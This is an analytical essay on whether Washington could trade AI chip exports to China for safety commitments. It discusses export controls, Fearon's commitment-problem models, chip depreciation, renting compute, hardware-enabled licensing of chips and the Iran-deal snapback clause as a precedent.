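The concessions Beijing got from the trade talks suggest a similar preference. Washington restricted exports of chip-design software in 2025, then withdrew the restrictions as relations improved. That November it also suspended the rule extending its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. Both changes made it easier for Chinese companies to design or make their own chips, although the blacklist rule covered many other industries too. Beijing has since had access to H200s but has mostly turned them away.

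There is no comparable public record of China specifically requesting chipmaking tools in exchange for something. Beijing objects to the tool controls along with all the others, and its spending on domestic toolmakers shows how much it wants the tools they block. It may not have made such a request because it didn't think asking would help.

### The controls on tools

The Trump administration has so far kept the main tool controls it inherited. Rhodium calls these controls "foundational", meaning they are intended to hold back Chinese chip production for the long term. It distinguishes them from "transactional" controls, such as those on design software, which Washington imposed and lifted as leverage in negotiations. The administration also ended the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their factories in China. Since January 2026, the two companies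 have needed annual licences.

The controls on chipmaking tools are weakest where they depend on allies. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of their most advanced machines, but Rhodium found in 2025 that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service equipment that SMIC relied on to make advanced chips. Such machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban on servicing could reduce Chinese output even without new restrictions on sales. BIS drafted a measure to impose American limits on servicing through the foreign direct product rule, but it lost momentum when Trump turned to trade negotiations with Beijing. The toolmakers argue that the controls mainly help Chinese competitors such as Naura and AMEC.

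Congress has taken up the problem in the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their tool controls with Washington's. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move in July to add three China-focused measures to the annual defence bill. The bills under discussion included the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three export-control bills. The package would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress had yet to vote on the final text.

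If the package passes, it will turn much of the split policy into law. China could still apply for H200s, but the president could not offer it Blackwells for a year and a half and would have to seek tighter controls on tools. Even without the new law, he would need Dutch and Japanese agreement to make a generous offer of tools, because those governments license many of the most important machines.

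### What is left to trade

It is unclear whether Washington got anything on AI in return for the H200. It certainly asked for money. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers". Trade peace probably mattered too. Trump allowed the sales after a summit with Xi, and AsiaOne's report on the end of shipments says the two governments negotiated the licensing arrangement. But neither government has published such a bargain, and China's reluctance to take the chips makes it unlikely that it conceded much for them.

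The conditions that BIS set out in January contain no Chinese commitment on testing models, publishing weights or limiting training. The closest they come is requiring Chinese companies that receive H200s to screen their customers and keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia. These rules are a small piece of nonproliferation that might be worth building on, but they bind individual companies, not the Chinese government, and apply only to particular chips.

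Washington could still attach safety conditions to future H200 licences, but Beijing declined the chips even when the only condition was a tariff. It is hard to imagine China agreeing to hold back open-weight models in return for H200s when 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong. Washington would need to make a better offer to get a deal that links chip exports to testing before publication.

Blackwell chips are the most obvious thing for Washington to offer. Sellers in China ask more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of an H200 server. But Beijing might refuse to depend on Blackwells for the same reasons it refused H200s, and Congress may soon ban their sale to China. High-bandwidth memory is closer to what Beijing has requested, and Washington could offer it in fixed quantities, but it would directly strengthen Huawei, the company the controls were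 first meant to stop. Chipmaking tools would be worth the most to Beijing, but McGuire and others who regard them as the foundation of the controls would oppose selling them most strongly.

Beijing values chipmaking tools largely for the independence they would bring, which is also why Washington withholds them. As a compromise, Washington could allow maintenance of machines already in Chinese factories for as long as China kept to an agreement on AI models. Even that would need Dutch and Japanese consent, and it would run counter to the aim of the MATCH Act.

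Suppose instead that the dependence policy had worked, and China relied on Nvidia for most of its computing power. China could still test models before release, stop its companies from publishing dangerous ones and screen the customers of its data centres, because none of this requires a domestic chip industry. Washington could also easily punish a breach by stopping chip deliveries.

A China that depended on American chips would also be a less useful partner in other ways. If the United States refused to supply a country that complied with the rules, China could not supply it instead. China would also hesitate to penalise a friend of the United States if Washington could cut off its chips in response. Other governments might conclude that China had signed only to keep its chip supply, and would then have more reason to see the rules as American. Moscow never had this problem with the NPT,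 because its nuclear industry did not depend on American supplies.

China would also keep trying to end its dependence on American chips. If it succeeded in the 2030s, Washington would lose its leverage over Chinese behaviour just as China became able to sell large numbers of AI chips to other countries.

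## Can a concession on chips be taken back if China breaks its word?

Washington could stop selling chips to China as soon as it discovered a broken promise, but it could not recover those already delivered. Beijing could drop a promise about AI models just as quickly and still keep the chips. This is one of the stronger arguments against trading chips for safety commitments, and it would hold even if Beijing signed in good faith.

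### A problem of commitment

The political scientist James Fearon described the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two states may both prefer a certain deal to none and still fail to make it, because no court or police force can hold them to it later. He calls this a commitment problem. It can arise even if neither state lies or misreads the other, because both can see in advance that one of them will have a reason to break the deal once it has grown stronger.

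The problem is worse when states bargain over something that itself brings power, such as strategic territory. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars and in the bargaining over Czechoslovakia at Munich.

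Chips are a little like those islands. With more chips, China could train better models and would be in a stronger position the next time the two governments negotiated. But unlike islands, chips wear out and fall behind newer ones.

### What a year of deliveries would leave behind

Suppose that Washington lets China have 120,000 chips in equal monthly shipments over a year, that each chip lasts five years, and that Beijing breaks its promise at the end of the twelfth month. All these numbers are assumptions. The average chip is then six months old and has 90% of its life left. China has had 60,000 chip-years of computing and has another 540,000 to come.

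If Chinese companies had rented the same chips in data centres under American control, they would have had the same 60,000 chip-years, but the operators could have cut them off that day. The companies would have kept only the models they had already trained, though those might be worth a lot.

Five years is a rough middle figure for a chip's useful life. Experts who spoke to CNN for *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought a chip could train large models for between 18 months and three years, then do lighter work for several more years. If only training counts and the limit is 18 months, the average chip has two-thirds of its useful life left when China breaks its word, instead of 90%. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University estimates that chips have a physical life of five to ten years but an economic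 life of three to five.

The economic life is shorter because owners replace working chips with better ones. A Chinese company that could no longer buy better ones would have little reason to scrap the old ones. Google still runs some of its own AI chips at full capacity after seven or eight years, according to Fortune (2025). Tom's Hardware calculated from Meta's records of one large training run that about 9% of the chips would fail each year. If that rate stayed constant, more than 60% would still work after five years, so China might well get more use out of them than the example assumes.

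Growth in the world's computing power reduces the loss. If the total triples every year, a fixed stock of chips has a third of its original share after one year and a ninth after two. Tripling may be slightly too fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in the past year, while an earlier Epoch AI estimate put growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. At those rates, the share would fall to between a seventh and an eleventh of its original level in two years. With tripling, the chips would provide about as much value over their remaining life as they would in eleven months at the share they had on the day of the breach. But two-thirds of that value would come in the first year, when Washington would be least able to do anything about it.

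This is somewhat reassuring if Washington mainly fears losing its lead, which depends on each country's share of chips. It does less to ease fears about the spread of dangerous models, because a cluster large enough to train such a model stays large enough however many chips other countries buy.

### Why tools are harder to take back

Chipmaking tools can keep producing chips after a breach. Suppose Washington had instead sold China tools that could make 120,000 chips a year for ten years, and Beijing broke its promise after the first year. The tools could still make chips for another nine years. Including the chips already made, China could expect about 5.9 million more chip-years of computing, eleven times what the year of chip deliveries would leave.

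That comparison somewhat overstates how much computing power the tools would leave China. Chinese chips would be slower than Nvidia's, and those made late in the decade would add little to China's share of world computing power if the world total kept tripling. Measured by that share, and ignoring the difference in speed, the tools would leave China with only about twice as much as the exported chips would.

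The more lasting difference is in bargaining power. A country that buys chips soon needs newer ones, so Washington can still threaten to stop selling them. If the country had its own chipmaking tools, that threat would weaken while the agreement was still in force, because it would need fewer foreign chips each year and its engineers would learn to run, repair and perhaps copy the machines. Washington would keep some leverage because the tools need foreign servicing and spare parts, but output would fall only gradually after it cut these off. High-bandwidth memory is somewhere in between. It can't be used to make more chips, but Huawei could stockpile it before a breach, and memory already packaged with a processor would work for as long as the processor did.

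### What Beijing would be risking

China also has reason to fear that the US would break a deal. Washington can restrict future chip sales at any time, as its sudden ban on the H20 showed. If a Chinese company held back a model for a year in return for chips and the chips then stopped coming, it could still publish the model, but the model would be outdated and would not attract all the users it could have gained a year earlier.

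Inspections would be even harder to undo. If the agreement collapsed, inspectors would still know how many chips a Chinese data centre held and how it was guarded. Their governments could use that information to tighten the controls, plan cyberattacks or, at worst, choose targets for military strikes.

Concessions that China cannot take back could make an agreement easier to reach. Fearon notes that a rising state can calm its rivals by giving up or limiting some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let the others gain something in compensation. China could similarly let inspectors survey its largest data centres before the first chips arrived. Washington would then have something permanent in exchange for chips it could not recover.

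A breach could also be permanent, since no one can recall a published model. Washington would therefore care more about deterring a breach than punishing it.

### When keeping the promise would pay

Leaving aside trust and reputation, Beijing has a reason to keep its promise only as long as

F > G

where F is the value to Beijing of the deliveries it still expects, and G is what it would gain by breaking the promise now. The chips it already has are on neither side of the inequality, because it keeps them in either case. They can still reduce F, since a country with plenty of chips has less need of the next shipment.

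This makes a deal with a fixed end fragile. Suppose Washington promises twelve shipments, each worth 1 to Beijing, and a breach would be worth 3. After the ninth shipment only three remain, so the value of future shipments (F) no longer exceeds the gain from a breach (G), and Beijing has no reason to keep complying. If Washington foresees this, it will not send the ninth. Beijing then expects fewer shipments and has reason to breach earlier, and the arrangement can unravel back to the start. Governments seldom reason that many steps ahead, but Beijing would still be tempted to breach near the end. Washington could keep F from shrinking by setting no final delivery date and supplying newer chips as the old ones aged.

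In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon works out a fuller condition. An agreement is enforceable, for each state, if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here z is the state's yearly gain from cooperation, a is its yearly gain from cheating before the other side responds, and c is its yearly cost once cooperation has collapsed. Δ is the time the other side takes to detect the cheating and respond, and r is the rate at which the state discounts the future. With invented values of z = 0.5, a = 2, c = 0.5 and r = 20% a year, the agreement survives if the other side responds within about two and a half years.

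A promise not to publish models seems to pass this test easily, because anyone can see a release within hours. But in Fearon's model the penalty hurts as soon as the other side responds, while a cut in chip deliveries would hurt China only as its existing chips aged. McGuire said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that stopping exports would have an effect only after "a lag of a few years". If the lag were three years, the agreement in this example would fail even if Washington noticed the breach at once.

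Leaving out an end date makes a chip agreement easier to enforce but could make the negotiations slower. Fearon finds that the more two states care about the future, the longer they hold out for better terms, since they will have to live with those terms for a long time.

### Small instalments

Shipping chips in small lots limits how much Washington can lose between checks. If it sends each month's shipment in exchange for that month's restraint, China can gain at most one shipment by breaking its word. But each shipment would give China five years of computing in return for one month of restraint, so Washington would have to keep the shipments small or value the restraint very highly.

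Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, with each division changing the odds in any later war. The states can avoid fighting if concessions can be as small as they like and each one shifts the odds only slightly. If even the smallest possible concession would sharply increase the other side's power, a state may fight rather than give up anything.

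If "no deal" replaces war in the model, it implies that chips are a better concession than chipmaking tools. Washington can license a few thousand chips at a time, and each batch adds little to what China can do, but the first EUV machine would give China an entirely new ability.

In the model, if extra territory greatly improves a state's chances in war, the weaker state gives up slice after slice, each too small to fight over, until it has almost nothing left. If extra territory matters less, the concessions stop at a rough balance. Washington cannot be sure which case computing power resembles, so it would be wise to set a ceiling on total chip deliveries before the first shipment.

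### Renting instead of selling

Renting out computing power is the easiest concession to withdraw. McGuire said on the podcast that if Chinese developers did all their work on American clouds, Washington could "press a button and shut that all off". Mallaby asked how it could do that without knowing which accounts were Chinese. This is a serious problem while Chinese developers have reason to hide, but it would be less serious under an agreement, because customers would have to identify themselves to get the computing power they had been promised.

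Current American policy is poorly suited to making a concession that can be taken back. Washington could cut off rented computing, but its remote-access rule restricts large rentals, while it licenses sales of H200s, which it cannot recover. It could use the rule's licences to grant and withdraw access to rented computing. Beijing would probably like this even less than buying H200s, since a Chinese company that rents depends on its supplier every day and has to trust a foreign operator with its data and unfinished models.

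### Chips that need permission to run

Engineers might be able to make a chip that China could own but Washington could still switch off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that gives each chip an allowance of computation. When the chip uses up its allowance, it stops until it receives a new licence. About 10,000 small security circuits would be spread across the chip, each able to block essential functions, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Washington could then sell chips and renew their licences every few months as long as China kept its promises.

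No one has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for such chips to be in wide enough use. That would be too late for a deal in the next few years. But a chips-for-safety trade would need the feature only in the chips Washington sold under it, so it might not have to wait for wide use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

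Chips that only report their location could show that a shipment had stayed in the right building, but they would not let Washington stop a Chinese company from using them there after China broke the agreement. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could also fake its location.

Beijing's distrust may be a greater obstacle than the engineering. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia over a suspected off switch in the H20, and a revocable concession would include one by design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that a country would have reason to refuse a licensing mechanism designed by its rival, since a hidden flaw could let the rival restrict its chips in unexpected ways. They mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards.

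They suggest putting two security processors in each device, one made by each side, and locking the device if the two outputs differ. They would also have testers take apart a random sample of chips. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips and the testers examined one chip in every thousand, the testers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad chip. These measures should reassure Beijing about secret spying or altered rules. They would help less with the fear of being cut off, because the American processor could presumably still lock the device by disagreeing with the Chinese one.

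### Automatic penalties and the Iran deal

An agreement can also state in advance that restrictions will return after a breach. The best-known precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was a party. Relief came in stages. Most sanctions ended only in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. Other restrictions were to expire over the following decade.

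The Iran nuclear deal's "snapback" clause made the return of UN sanctions almost impossible to block. If a participant reported a significant breach, the old sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief, as UN News (2025) explains. That required nine votes and no veto, according to RFE/RL (2025). Any Western permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions with its veto, and Russia and China could not use theirs to stop it.

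Britain, France and Germany used the clause on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that the resolution to continue relief failed on 19 September by four votes to nine, with two abstentions. China voted for the resolution. Russia and China also tried and failed to win six more months, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The snapback clause restored UN sanctions on Iran, as its drafters intended, but the results were mixed. China and Russia denied that the Europeans had the legal standing to use it, as bne IntelliNews reported in *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025), and this gave them an excuse not to enforce the sanctions. Iran then moved to suspend its latest arrangement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. With sanctions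 already back, Iran had less to lose by keeping inspectors out. The sanctions also could not erase what its engineers had learned about enrichment.

China could reasonably ask what would stop a later US president from abandoning a deal on chips, as President Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. He withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the next year.

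In some ways, snapback would be easier to arrange for chips. Washington would not need a UN vote, because the controls are its own. BIS could issue licences that lapsed every three months unless officials certified that China had kept its promise. That would make it harder to overlook a breach for the sake of good relations, as the Clinton administration had reason to do over the M-11 missiles. If the deal included tools or servicing, the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to agree to the same rule beforehand.

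The Iranian clause also had an expiry date, October 2025, after which the Europeans would lose their power to restore sanctions. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, but the two sides did not agree in time. A chip agreement should avoid a fixed expiry date. It could instead keep its clause in force for as long as deliveries continue.

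The agreement could also name the events that would stop deliveries, such as the publication of a model above the agreed threshold without the agreed tests, so that the two governments would not have to argue over what counts as a significant breach. If Washington stopped deliveries for any other reason, such as a dispute over tariffs, Beijing would no longer be bound by its promise, so each government would have something to lose by abandoning the agreement.
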